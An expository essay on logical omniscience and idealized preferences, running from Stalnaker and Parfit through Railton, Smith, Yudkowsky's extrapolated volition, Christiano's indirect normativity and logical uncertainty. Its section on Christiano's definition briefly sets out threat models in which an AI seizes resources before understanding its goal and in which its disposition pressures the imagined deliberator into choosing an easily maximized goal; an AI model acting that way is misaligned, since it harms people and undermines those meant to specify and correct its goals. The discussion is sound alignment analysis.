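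### What kind of idealization is closure?

In *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991), Robert Stalnaker asked whether the idealization of closure is supposed to be a simplification or an ideal to aspire to. Sven Ove Hansson draws a similar distinction in *Knowledge and Inquiry*, a collection of essays on Levi.

Stalnaker pointed out that the simplification distorts any situation in which people reason, because a logically omniscient person has no need to reason. An economist can perhaps ignore the time shoppers take to add up prices, but nobody can study how people deliberate using a model in which all the deliberation has already taken place. Treating closure as an ideal avoids this problem, but it requires an explanation of why limited beings should aspire to something they can't achieve.

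Stalnaker argued that we cannot settle what a person believes by treating beliefs as sentences stored in the mind, because a belief also has to be available when the person needs it. If storage were all that mattered, a person would believe only the stored sentences, and closure would simply be false. But suppose that someone has memorized a telephone directory arranged by name. She can give the number for any name at once, but to find the name for a number she may have to go through thousands of entries. The information is stored in both cases, but the second takes so much searching that it resembles calculation. There is therefore no obvious boundary between what she already believes and what she could work out.

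Levi and Brandom both treat closure as a standard. Hinzen objects that Levi's theory therefore leaves us without an explanation of what people actually do. We cannot predict from the traveller's commitment to a route that she will take it, or even that she would recognize it on a map. A theory that equates what she wants with what her values commit her to is applying a standard to her, and further argument is needed to show that it describes her mind.

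### Harman's objection

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that logic has no special connection with reasoning. Implication is a relation between claims, while inference is a process in which a person changes her beliefs. Rules about implication do not determine which changes she should make.

Suppose a man believes that the bakery opens on Mondays and that today is Monday. These beliefs imply that the bakery is open, but he arrives and finds it closed. He should give up one of the two beliefs rather than conclude that the bakery is open after all.

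Harman also objected that closure would clutter the mind. A person who believes that it is raining would have to believe that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, that it is raining or the moon is made of chalk, and so on without end. Nobody has any reason to spend time and memory on these claims.

The commitment theory deals easily with clutter, since a commitment takes up no memory. Skovgaard-Olsen adds that the speaker need not think about trivial consequences because nobody is likely to use them in a challenge.

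The bakery requires more care over how to state the obligation. MacFarlane described 36 principles that might connect logic with belief. They vary in whether they impose an obligation, a permission or only a reason, for example, and whether the person has to know about the implication. They also vary in what the "ought" applies to. Compare these two formulations:

- If a person believes the premises, she ought to believe the conclusion.
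- A person ought to see to it that, if she believes the premises, she believes the conclusion.

The man at the bakery can satisfy the version that begins "a person ought to see to it" by dropping a premise. Skovgaard-Olsen uses this form for the speaker's obligation. The speaker must either acknowledge the consequence or withdraw something that implies it, and logic doesn't determine which.

A person who is committed to a claim in this sense may therefore never come to accept it, even with unlimited time to think. She might find the claim unbelievable and change her premises instead. Suppose someone ranks populations by their total welfare, because the rule gives sensible answers in the cases she has considered. She then notices that the rule ranks 2,000 people with a welfare of 1 above 10 people with a welfare of 100, since the totals are 2,000 and 1,000. She may accept this or abandon the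 rule. An idealized version of her that automatically accepted every consequence of her present values would lack one of the main ways people find out that their values are mistaken.

### The preface paradox

In 1965 the logician David Makinson described an author who believes every claim in her book but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable. Suppose the book contains 500 claims and she has credence 0.99 in each. If the claims are independent, her credence that they are all true should be 0.99^500, or about 0.007.

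No contradiction arises as long as she assigns only credences to the claims. If she believes each of the 500 claims outright, closure requires her to believe that they are all true, but she also believes that at least one is false. Harman and others took such cases to show that it can be rational to keep beliefs that one knows to be inconsistent.

Skovgaard-Olsen replies that the author plays two roles. In the chapters she makes claims and undertakes to defend them. In the preface she acts as her own scorekeeper and assesses those claims as she would another person's. Scorekeepers usually find mistakes by comparing a speaker's claims with their own beliefs. Because the author can compare her claims only with her own beliefs, every claim in the book looks correct to her, and she can admit her fallibility only by contradicting herself.

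He therefore recommends that readers keep two scores. One contains the claims in the chapters, which readers can check and use as usual. The other adds the remarks in the preface, which make it inconsistent, so readers should not rely on it as a whole. This explains why a modest preface does not make a book useless or its author irrational. But her beliefs are still inconsistent, because she believes everything on both scores, and a theory that extends her beliefs to all their consequences has to specify which beliefs it starts from.

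Levi's answer is stricter. In his theory, full belief rules out any serious possibility of error, so an author who fully believed all 500 claims could not also believe that the book contains a mistake. Gava, in *Isaac Levi, Pragmatism and Inquiry*, explains that Levi still allows people to regard their current beliefs as open to later correction. The author could therefore consistently say that future evidence may change her mind.

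Moral opinions raise the same problem. A thoughtful person may hold hundreds of them and expect a few to be wrong. She can reasonably rely on a conclusion that depends on two of them, but she has good reason to doubt a conclusion that depends on all of them, even if every step of the argument is valid.

### Frege's axioms

Unlike the author of a modest preface, Frege did not know that his beliefs conflicted. In 1893 he published axioms from which he hoped to derive arithmetic. They implied that, for any condition, there is a collection of exactly the things that meet it. In June 1902, while the second volume was being printed, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. By its own condition for membership, this collection is a member of itself if and only if it is not.

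Frege's axioms had therefore committed him to a contradiction for nine years. Skovgaard-Olsen quotes the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's judgment that Frege was not irrational to believe the axioms, and would have been irrational only if he had kept them after reading the letter. Frege immediately saw the force of the letter's argument.

Frege would also have accepted that his axioms were consistent, although he could not have hoped to prove this from them. A theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 shows that no consistent theory of the usual kind that covers basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Yet, as *Reflecting on believability* notes, many philosophers consider it irrational to accept a theory without accepting that it is consistent. If they are right, people's commitments extend beyond the logical consequences of what they believe.

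In classical logic, a contradiction entails every claim, and the proof takes only two steps. Suppose someone accepts both P and not-P. P entails "P or Q" for any claim Q. Not-P rules out P, which leaves Q. Frege's axioms were inconsistent, so they implied both that 2 + 2 = 4 and that 2 + 2 = 5.

Levi accepts that an inconsistent believer can no longer separate serious possibilities from the rest, because her beliefs rule out everything. Olsson objected that she could not reason her way out, since she would have to reason from the same inconsistent beliefs. Levi later replied that people escape inconsistency by routine rather than by deliberation.

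Brandom's theory avoids attributing every claim to her. If a man promises to be in Paris and in Rome at noon, we conclude that he cannot keep both promises, not that he has also promised to be in Tokyo. Similarly, a scorekeeper who finds a contradiction withholds entitlement from the conflicting claims. Skovgaard-Olsen suggests that the scorekeeper can then stop adding consequences, because he has already learned what he needed to know. The scorekeeper can do this without rejecting classical logic.

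Stopping is sensible for a scorekeeper with limited time, but an ideal reasoner cannot stop, because by definition she accepts every consequence of her beliefs. She has to remove the contradiction first, and logic does not determine how. Frege weakened his axiom about collections, but other logicians later showed that his repair failed. In 1908 Russell published a theory in which it makes no sense to ask whether a collection is a member of itself, and Ernst Zermelo published one that restricts which collections exist. Both theories block Russell's argument, but they are based on different views of what is wrong with Frege's assumptions.

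### Mere addition

Values can conflict in the same hidden way. The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave a famous example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The following version uses invented numbers for three possible populations:

- A consists of 10 people, each with a welfare of 100.
- A+ consists of the same 10 people at 100 and another 10 people at 40, whose lives are well worth living.
- B consists of 20 people, each at 80.

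Suppose that someone believes the following:

- A+ is at least as good as A. The extra people have good lives, and their existence makes nobody worse off.
- B is better than A+. It has more welfare in total and distributes it equally.
- B is worse than A. Everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B.
- "Better" is transitive. If x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z.

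B is worse than A but better than A+, so by transitivity A+ is worse than A. A+ therefore cannot be at least as good as A, and the weaker claim that it is "not worse" than A also fails.

Parfit had another reason to resist the conclusion that B is better than A. By repeatedly adding people with lower welfare and then equalizing, one can move from A to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit used the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that such a population would be better than A.

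Each of the rules below gives a consistent and transitive ranking, and each gives up a different belief from the list:

| What the rule compares | A | A+ | B | Belief it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,600 | B is worse than A |
| Average welfare | 100 | 70 | 80 | A+ is at least as good as A |
| Welfare of the best-off person | 100 | 100 | 80 | B is better than A+ |

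A person could also keep all three comparisons and deny that "better" is transitive, as some philosophers do. Logic only rules out holding all four beliefs together. She may have excellent reasons to prefer one way out, such as her strong conviction that A+ is no worse than A, but those reasons don't come from logic.

Levi offered a general rule for this situation. As Gava describes it, a person who finds that a new belief contradicts an old one can drop the new belief, drop the old one or suspend judgement about both. She should choose whichever option loses the least valuable information, and suspend judgement if there is a tie. The rule is useful if she knows how much she values each belief, but in the case of mere addition she is still trying to work that out. She may keep transitivity and total welfare if she cares most about simple general principles, or the three comparisons if she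 cares most about her reactions to particular cases.

She might instead suspend judgement among the rankings. In *Hard Choices* (1986), Levi argued that people can act rationally while their values remain in conflict, and may choose any option that is best on at least one ranking they have not ruled out. B is best by total welfare, A is best by average welfare, and A and A+ tie for best by the welfare of the best-off person. She would be consistent but could choose any of the three.

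### Knowing the consequences of one's values

The phrase "what she would want if she knew all the consequences of her values" suggests that an idealized person keeps her present values and adds whatever follows from them. This works for the traveller, whose aim is clear and whose table contains no contradictions, but not for someone with the four beliefs about A, A+ and B. If she keeps all four and accepts whatever follows, she will conclude both that A is better than B and that B is better than A. She will also have to accept every other claim, because in classical logic a contradiction entails everything.

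A theorist who wants useful advice from an idealized version of this person therefore has to say how that version revises her beliefs. Two versions could start with the same beliefs, make no logical mistakes, and still rank A and B in opposite orders because one gave up a comparison that the other kept. In his 2004 proposal for extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this sort of self-contradiction "muddle".

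More computing power would not remove the need to choose. A version of the person with unlimited computing power could list every consistent set of beliefs she might adopt in place of her present ones and work out everything that follows from each. She would then know exactly what she would give up by adopting each set, which the actual person does not. She would still need some way to decide which set to adopt, and the theorist would have to explain why that way of deciding belongs to the person whose wishes are in question.

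## 1986 to 2012: Idealized advisers and extrapolated volition

Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water does not really want to drink the bleach. Philosophers have long used such cases to argue that a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew more. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's good is what he would desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of the acts open to him. John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi later proposed versions that add careful reflection. crazy88 and a co-author collect these definitions in an essay on the internet forum LessWrong.

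None of the definitions mentions logic. Sidgwick's "consequences" are the effects of an act, such as being poisoned, not the claims that follow from a belief. Harsanyi asks what a person would prefer if she "always reasoned with the greatest possible care", but the traveller with 20 towns could carefully add up distances for a year and still not know the shortest route.

A fully informed person also has different needs from the actual one. Someone who wants to see a film has a reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her already knows and has no wish to look it up. Several philosophers therefore ask what the improved version would advise the actual person to do. Asking for advice also helps with logic. In Savage's theory, a coherent person never has a reason to pay for a computation because she is already certain of the result, but as an adviser she could still tell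 the actual traveller to open her laptop.

### Railton and Smith

In 1986 the American philosopher Peter Railton identified a person's good with what that person would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed and "entirely free of cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality". A lapse of instrumental rationality is a failure to take suitable means to one's ends. Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk because it reminds him of home. He does not realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. His idealized adviser, Lonnie-Plus, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead.

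Lonnie-Plus needs a few facts about dehydration and hardly any reasoning. The implications of Railton's definition for the traveller are less clear. She has made no error by not knowing the shortest route, since she has not denied anything that follows from her table. In Parikh's terms, she is incomplete but not incoherent. If the definition requires only freedom from error, her adviser might not know the route either. But Railton also gives the adviser "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers", which suggests that it has no limits on what it can work out. On that reading, the adviser is logically omniscient or close to it.

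In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the Australian philosopher Michael Smith made a broader claim, about what people have reason to do and not only what is good for them. He argued, roughly, that a person has most reason to do what she would want herself to do if she had no false beliefs, had all the relevant true ones, and had made her desires as coherent and unified as possible.

Coherence in Smith's sense goes beyond logical consequence. Suppose someone wants to help her sister, her neighbour and a colleague. She may adopt a general desire to help people in need, because it explains and justifies the three desires she already has. Those three desires do not entail the general one, so she would make no logical mistake if she never adopted it. Smith expects fully rational people to end up with the same desires. But the person with the four conflicting beliefs about populations A, A+ and B can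 become coherent in several ways, which is a reason to doubt that they would.

The word "relevant" causes a different problem. Derek Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, points out that Smith cannot define the relevant facts as those that bear on what a person has reason to do, because reasons are what the theory is supposed to explain. In later papers Smith describes the ideal agent as having all true beliefs. This makes the agent logically omniscient, at least in its beliefs. Theorems and the consequences of true claims are all true, so an agent who believes all truths and no falsehoods satisfies closure.

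Giving the agent only the relevant consequences of her beliefs would be a more modest idealization, but it would be circular in the same way. It would also be hard to apply, because people often cannot tell whether a consequence is relevant until they have worked it out.

### Can an omniscient agent deliberate?

Baker argues that Smith's agent is impossible. His argument starts with three premises:

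- If a perfectly rational agent knows that she will do something, she cannot deliberate about whether to do it.
- Every perfectly rational agent can deliberate about something.
- An omniscient agent knows, for every possible act, whether she will do it.

It follows that no agent is both perfectly rational and omniscient. If so, a theory like Smith's explains reasons in terms of the choices of an agent who could not exist.

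Baker revises the premises to meet several objections. One objection is that people often know what they will do because they have decided to do it, and this knowledge does not threaten their deliberation. He therefore limits the argument to knowledge with some other basis, such as a brain scan or an infallible oracle. An omniscient agent would have this kind of knowledge too. If an oracle tells her she will mow the lawn, and she knows the oracle is right, further deliberation seems pointless, even if she had already decided to mow it.

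Ordinary predictions also leave room for doubt. A writer may know from experience that he will not finish a paper without a deadline, yet still sensibly consider finishing it, because this time could be an exception. Baker replies that an omniscient agent would be certain of everything she knows. Otherwise her small doubts would add up, like those of the author with the modest preface, and she would be too uncertain to know that every claim on a very long list of truths was true.

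The philosopher David Hunt raised a deeper objection to an earlier argument of this kind. Even if a woman will stay at home tonight, he argued, it does not follow that she cannot go out, and a rational person should not reason as though it did. Baker accepts that fatalist thinking may distort our intuitions about such cases. He therefore offers a formal argument that a perfectly rational, omniscient agent would still have to reason like a fatalist. The argument assumes certain constraints on how her intentions must fit her beliefs, so someone who rejects those constraints can reject the conclusion.

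A theorist might try to save the ideal agent by withholding from her only the facts about what she will do, but this is much harder if she is logically omniscient. The complete facts about her brain and surroundings, together with the laws of nature, may entail what she will do. If they do, she will know it immediately, so the theorist has to withhold some of those facts too. A person with human powers of reasoning could have the same facts and never derive the prediction.

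Logical omniscience alone does not cause the problem. A logically omniscient traveller who knows her aim and her table knows which route is shortest, and can infer that she will take it. But she infers this from her reasons for taking it, so in Baker's terms her knowledge rests on her conclusion about what to do and does not prevent her from choosing.

An adviser may also escape Baker's argument because she only has to wish that someone else would act a certain way. A man can hope that his friend takes a job without deciding anything himself. Baker sets aside theories of personal good such as Railton's, but suspects that his argument affects only some of them. Smith cannot give up deliberation as easily, because he wants to explain reasons by describing what happens when someone deliberates perfectly. Baker thinks the problem arises because perfecting one part of deliberation, such as gathering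 facts, can prevent the other parts from working.

### Fred's box and the banana

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to specify a goal for an extremely powerful AI. He proposed that the AI should carry out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, but only where these extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough.

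Yudkowsky introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. Fred asked for box A only because he thought it held the diamond. If he gets box A, he will be disappointed and wish he had chosen differently.

Fred lacks a fact. More thinking would not help him, since nothing he knows implies that the diamond is in box B. A logically omniscient Fred with the same information would be just as likely to ask for box A.

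Yudkowsky illustrates "thought faster" with someone who wants to use an elaborate system of ropes and sticks to get a banana. If she spent another week thinking, she would find and prefer a simple method that uses only three ropes and a teddy bear. Assuming that she already knows what equipment she has and how it works, she could find this method without learning any new facts.

He extends "thought faster" to cover thinking smarter, which he describes as "straightforward transforms of existing cognitive processes" that use more computing power or more neurons. The resulting person still thinks in recognizably the same way and can work out only a limited amount. A version of the traveller that thinks a thousand times faster could solve the 20-town problem by hand in less than a week instead of 13 years. But even one that thinks a billion times faster could not solve the 60-town problem by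 the same method in her lifetime.

Some corrections draw only on a person's own motives and ideals, without outside facts or longer calculations. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that he wants to stop Steve from hurting people. In fact he hates Steve and has made up the justification. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a person who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition, given Fred's real motive and the sort of person he wants to be.

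### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can become less reliable. He considers the definitions provisional:

- Spread is unpredictability in what a person would want. There might be a 30% chance that she will want a banana tomorrow, because it depends on quantum randomness, on unknown facts or on a computation that is too hard to carry out.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone might not want a banana if she gets one, but complain that she wanted one if she does not.
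- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, and how far the extrapolation proceeded by firm steps. At a short distance she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance she would need a long education, and at a long distance she would find the wish incomprehensible.

The definition of spread includes outcomes that are fixed but too hard to compute. If the AI knew every logical consequence of its information, it would never face this kind of spread. Yudkowsky therefore does not assume that the extrapolating system is logically omniscient. He treats the result of an infeasible computation like an undiscovered fact, to which the system can assign probabilities.

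A result can be distant under one part of the definition of distance but not the other. Suppose a computer takes a trillion simple steps to find a traveller the shortest route through 60 towns. She will readily accept the route, because she understands what it is for and why she wants it, but she could never follow a complete explanation of why no other route is shorter. So the length of a calculation is a poor guide to how strange she will find its result.

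To illustrate great distance, Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI but has to decide how to program one. Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he cannot yet ask. Different possible future Freds would probably write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognize himself in any of them. Even so, some of his present wishes clearly apply. He would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, although he does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

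Distance counts against acting on an extrapolated wish, especially a wish to do something rather than to avoid something. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our very distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

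Yudkowsky recommends even more caution between humans. If Fred hears an argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that. Hintikka's test for knowledge also depends on what people would accept after hearing an argument. Yudkowsky does not apply the same limit to powerful machines. In his view, giving Fred a genie that warned him about a deadly wish and then granted it would be little better than shooting him.

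These passages describe better information and more thought, with growing caution as the results become harder to explain. They don't require the extrapolated person to know every consequence of her beliefs and values, but they don't permanently rule it out. Yudkowsky also wants the procedure to extrapolate people in the way they would wish, and he allows it to rewrite itself, so it could adopt a much longer extrapolation if people's extrapolated wishes favoured one.

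### Defining what is good or finding it out

crazy88 and the co-author distinguish between idealized and extrapolated agents. A theorist gives an idealized agent certain features by stipulation, perhaps including logical omniscience and infinite speed of thought. An extrapolated agent is what the actual person would become after certain changes, and she need not be perfect in any way. They classify Yudkowsky's proposal as extrapolation.

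They also think that Yudkowsky can tolerate more error than Railton. Railton wanted to say what a person's good is, so a single case in which the adviser is clearly wrong counts against his theory. Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that would help an AI discover what people value with reasonable accuracy.

This difference matters for a group of objections that the philosopher David Sobel published in 1994. A person's outlook changes over her life, so her improved version at 20 may give different advice from her improved version at 60. crazy88 and the co-author suggest simulating many versions of her, taken from different times and developed in different ways, and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. They adapt this idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The result of a vote would be a strange definition of someone's good, but it might be a useful estimate of it.

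Sobel also argues that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life may leave a person unable to experience another without bias. He considers an adviser who lives every possible life in turn, forgets each one before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end, which might well drive her mad. If Sobel is right about such lives, logical omniscience would not help an adviser know what they are like, because that does not follow from anything she believed before living them. The members of the parliament would also lack some of this knowledge, since none of them would have lived every life.

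Yudkowsky replied underneath the essay with a comparison to chess. A programmer can use a definition of a winning position that the computer can check, but not an instruction to play wise and well-informed moves. With enough computing power, the program could then play perfectly by searching every possible continuation, and with less it can approximate perfect play. He wanted a similar account of human wishes, one that could guide an AI even though nobody could calculate the exact answer.

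### Rightness as a logical function

In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky gives a similar account of moral terms. Xannon, Yancy and Zaire have a pie to divide, and none of them has a special claim to it, such as having done extra work. He argues that fairness in this case is the mathematical procedure of dividing the pie into equal parts. With three people, the procedure assigns each of them a third, whether or not they divide the pie that way.

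On this view, a person can be ignorant about fairness because she doesn't know the facts or because she hasn't worked out what the procedure implies given those facts. Suppose that two heirs are dividing 60 heirlooms. They agree on what each item is worth, and they agree that the fair division is the one that makes the total values of their shares as close as possible. There are 2^59, or about 6 × 10^17, ways to divide the items, so the heirs can still be unsure which division is fair, only because they haven't done the calculation.

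Rightness in general would presumably be a far more complicated function of the facts. People could know everything about the physical world and still be uncertain about what is right, for the same reason the traveller is uncertain about her route. A logically omniscient person who knew the facts and knew exactly which function "right" referred to would have no moral uncertainty.

But nobody has written the function down. People have moral reactions and habits of argument, and these may fit several functions or none. The person with the four beliefs about populations would need to give one up before any consistent ranking could express her view. Her uncertainty about which to give up differs from uncertainty about the output of a known function.

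*Morality Isn't Logical* contrasts moral arguments with proofs. Mathematicians have reliable ways to check a proof, and if their axioms are consistent, nobody will later prove the opposite. But even when a moral argument seems convincing, a convincing argument for the other side can always turn up. One reader defended Yudkowsky by suggesting that the disagreement would vanish if both sides avoided the words "morality" and "logical". This is plausible for the pie, where almost everyone would accept the same definition of a fair division, but less plausible for population ethics, where thoughtful people would choose different definitions.

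Another question is whether extrapolation should define the right answer or only help to find it. Someone who wants to know the trillionth digit of π could sensibly ask what she would say after more thought and with better tools, but the digit does not depend on her answer. If rightness is like the digit, her improved self can be wrong about it. But if there is no right answer independent of the extrapolation, choices such as how long to extrapolate help determine what is right, a problem that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith later examined in detail.

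### Christiano's formal definition

By 2012, idealized preferences were an established idea in discussions of advanced AI. Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) recommended theories based on them as a promising way to specify an AI's goals. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) tried to state one such theory precisely. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's name for giving an AI a process that determines its goals instead of a list of goals.

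The definition works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers collect very detailed data about a real person's brain.
2. They define a virtual person as the simplest mathematical system that would match the data. They do not have to find this system to define it.
3. They define a virtual setting that contains an idealized computer with unlimited time and memory. The virtual person can run programs on it and read the results.
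4. In this setting he can think for as long as he likes. He can design a pleasant environment, make virtual copies of himself and recreate other people to work with.
5. When he has finished, he gives an output. This defines the AI's utility function, the measure of success that the AI tries to maximize.

*Superintelligence 21*, a discussion guide to part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes the use of brain data, computing power and virtual copies. In discussion, Christiano explained that the virtual person would probably output a number, which the AI would try to make high, rather than write out a list of goals.

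An AI's choices could affect the result of an imaginary person's deliberation, even though that result is the answer to a mathematical question. With unlimited computing power, the virtual person could simulate worlds like ours, including the AI and its actions, and choose a number that reflects how well things went. He might output a higher number if the AI would cure a disease than if it would cause one.

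No one has to carry out this deliberation to state the goal. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to define but very hard to calculate exactly. The comparison also shows how someone can estimate an answer without the full calculation. By the prime number theorem, the proportion of primes below a large number x is about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of x, which here is roughly one in 8.8 × 10^29.

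Mathematicians have proved that this estimate is accurate, but nobody has proved a comparable theorem about what a person would conclude after centuries with an unlimited computer. Researchers have since looked for more general methods for estimating the results of unfinished computations.

The virtual person is not logically omniscient either. He has to choose which programs to run, and he has to understand their results with a human mind, at least until he finds a way to improve it. His computer is also subject to Church and Turing's theorem, so it cannot determine, for every program, whether that program will stop.

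This creates a practical problem for the definition, because if the virtual person starts a program that never stops and waits for the result, he may never produce an output. Christiano considered stopping any program after, say, a million years, but he ultimately wanted the virtual person to be able to run programs for any length of time. A reader suggested giving the imaginary computer an instruction that reports whether any given program stops. Nobody would have to build this computer, since it would exist only in the definition, but the definition might be harder for the AI to reason about.

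### How the machine would estimate its goal

The AI faces logical uncertainty, because its goal follows from a definition it already has. It cannot run the full deliberation, so it has to act on an estimate. Christiano thought an estimate might be enough. People can predict that the virtual person would disapprove of an AI that tortured human beings, even though they cannot simulate him. If the AI could reason as well as people, it could reach the same conclusion.

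A critic answered with a variation in which the AI receives only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code that identifies the data but can't in practice be used to recover it. The definition now begins with a search through every possible set of data for the one that matches the hash. Mathematically, this leads to the same virtual person and the same goal. We can still predict that he would oppose torture, but the AI cannot learn this from the definition. A definition can therefore determine what the AI should do without giving it any practical way to find out.

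Christiano replied that the AI could learn from people's ability to predict one another, or could ask them. The critic doubted that this would work at the start, because the AI would need a good model of human beings before it could use their predictions, and would need to know what torture is before it could ask about it. Nobody knows how to define torture formally.

A related danger arises while the AI is still learning. Computing power, energy and raw materials would be useful for almost any goal, and would also help the AI find out what its own goal is. Readers worried that the AI might seize these resources and do great damage before it understood that the virtual person would object. Christiano hoped it would recognize the obvious objections early on.

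*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* questions whether the definition can be neutral about values. For example, the researchers would have to choose whether the virtual person gets hungry. The author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But the capacity to suffer from hunger may also be part of what makes people care about others. Hundreds of years of deliberation could magnify the effects of the researchers' choice.

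They would also have to decide how long the deliberation should last. Christiano would let it continue until its conclusions could reasonably be expected to have settled. This avoids choosing an exact number of years, but where the conclusions settled might depend on the person deliberating and on what he did first. Critics pointed out that the person might change his values, lose himself in entertainment, or decide that the inhabitants of his virtual world mattered more than the people outside it.

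Another objection is that the AI might influence its own goal. The virtual person has a reason to predict how the AI would respond to different outputs. Suppose he predicts that it will cause a disaster unless his output is one that it can easily maximize. He may then choose that output to prevent the disaster, in which case the AI's disposition has changed his decision even though the AI sent him no message.

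A defender replied that the AI has this influence only if the virtual person takes its behaviour into account. He could avoid simulating it until he understood the risks, just as he should avoid running any other dangerous program. But if the number he outputs is supposed to depend on what the AI does, he or someone working with him eventually has to consider its actions. The defender answered that the people inside could first decide, without modelling the AI, how to measure success, and only then apply that measure to what it does.

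Christiano claimed only that this was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not recommend building an AI with this goal, or consider the definition an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Its precision made it easier to see what might go wrong. He later said that his basic concern was whether an AI able to acquire power could reason about such an abstract definition. A smaller concern was that the definition relied on the decisions of imaginary people whose circumstances were very unlike ours.

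Christiano kept the general idea of judging outcomes by a person's considered opinion. In *Indirect decision theory*, he defines the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be after idealized reflection.

### The question-answer counterfactual interval

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Tamsin Leake proposed a definition that starts from an actual period in someone's life. A person saves a large file of random data, called the question. She then works on her computer for a fixed period, such as a day, and saves a second file, called the answer. The question is long enough that nothing else is likely to contain the same data, which should make it possible to pick out the file in a mathematical description of the world.

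The AI's goal refers to what the second file would have contained if the first had been different, which is the "counterfactual" in the name. For example, if the question file had contained a request to work out what an AI should do, the person would have spent the day on that request and saved her conclusions.

The person could not solve the problem in a day, but her answer could become the question for another imagined version of the same day. A thousand years of work would take about 365,000 such days. On each one she would be as rested, and as close to her ordinary life, as she was on the actual day, whereas Christiano's virtual person might have to spend centuries in an artificial environment.

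But she would remember nothing from the other days. Everything she learned would have to go into the answer file, in a form she could understand and use within a day. If she were solving the traveller's problem, she could save a table of the best partial routes and continue from it. A change in moral outlook that came from months of reading and conversation would be harder to pass on, because the next version would have only a written description of it.

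The AI still could not carry out the calculation and would have to estimate the result. It would also need an exact account of where the two files are in the physical world and what it means to replace one of them. Christiano's definition avoids the second problem because his virtual person exists only in the mathematics.

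## 2004 to 2023: Probabilities for claims not yet proved

An AI with Christiano's goal would have to estimate the result of a calculation it could never finish. Savage's bettor faces a smaller version of the same problem when someone offers her a bet on a remote digit of π. Hacking excused her from being certain of truths she had not proved, but gave her little guidance on which credences to have in the meantime. From 2004 onwards, several researchers tried to provide that guidance.

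Haim Gaifman proposed in 2004 that a person's credences need only be coherent relative to a limited set of sentences. She must be certain of a proof's conclusion if every step is in the set, but she may remain uncertain if the proof needs sentences from outside it. For example, a treasurer whose set contains the figures and the running totals must be certain of the final total, but she may be uncertain of a theorem about prime numbers.

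Abram Demski's logical prior (2012) sets the credence in a claim to the chance that it belongs to a theory built by a random process. The idealized process draws sentences at random, favoring short ones, and keeps each sentence that is consistent with the axioms and everything kept so far. No program can always tell whether a sentence is consistent with the others, so a real program has to keep sentences provisionally and withdraw them when it finds a contradiction. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues credit Demski's algorithm with becoming coherent in the limit, but they wanted credences that also become reasonable before the claims are proved.

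In 2014 Christiano suggested a method meant to be practical for a computer. It assigns credences to a finite set of sentences and imposes only constraints that the computer can check. For example, the credence in A must equal the credence in "A and B" plus the credence in "A and not B". The credences can still violate logical relations that the computer has not yet discovered.

### Why no program can be fully coherent

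Some compromise of this kind is unavoidable, because no program can compute credences that give 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and 0 to every claim that the axioms refute. This is stronger than Church and Turing's result about the sorter, which had to identify the claims that the axioms leave undecided. Here the task is impossible even though the program may give those claims any credence.

Suppose there were such a program, called the assessor. Given any arithmetical claim, it stops and reports a credence. A programmer could then write a second program, the contrarian, which does the following:

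1. It constructs a copy of its own text, which a standard programming technique allows.
2. It writes down the arithmetical claim C, which amounts to "the contrarian eventually stops and prints YES".
3. It runs the assessor on C.
4. If the assessor reports a credence above 1/2, the contrarian prints NO. Otherwise it prints YES.

The contrarian always stops because the assessor always stops. If the contrarian prints YES, its run can be written out as a proof of C from the axioms, so the assessor should have given C a credence of 1, but it gave at most 1/2. If the contrarian prints NO, its run can be written out as a refutation of C, so the assessor should have given C a credence of 0, but it gave more than 1/2. The assessor is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

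The argument assumes that the axioms are consistent, so no claim is both a theorem and refutable. Logicians call the set of theorems and the set of refutable claims inseparable because no program can sort every theorem into one group and every refutable claim into another, even if it may put undecided claims in either. The assessor would have separated them at a probability of 1/2, so the proof also rules out any program that merely gives every theorem a probability above 1/2 and every refutable claim a probability below it.

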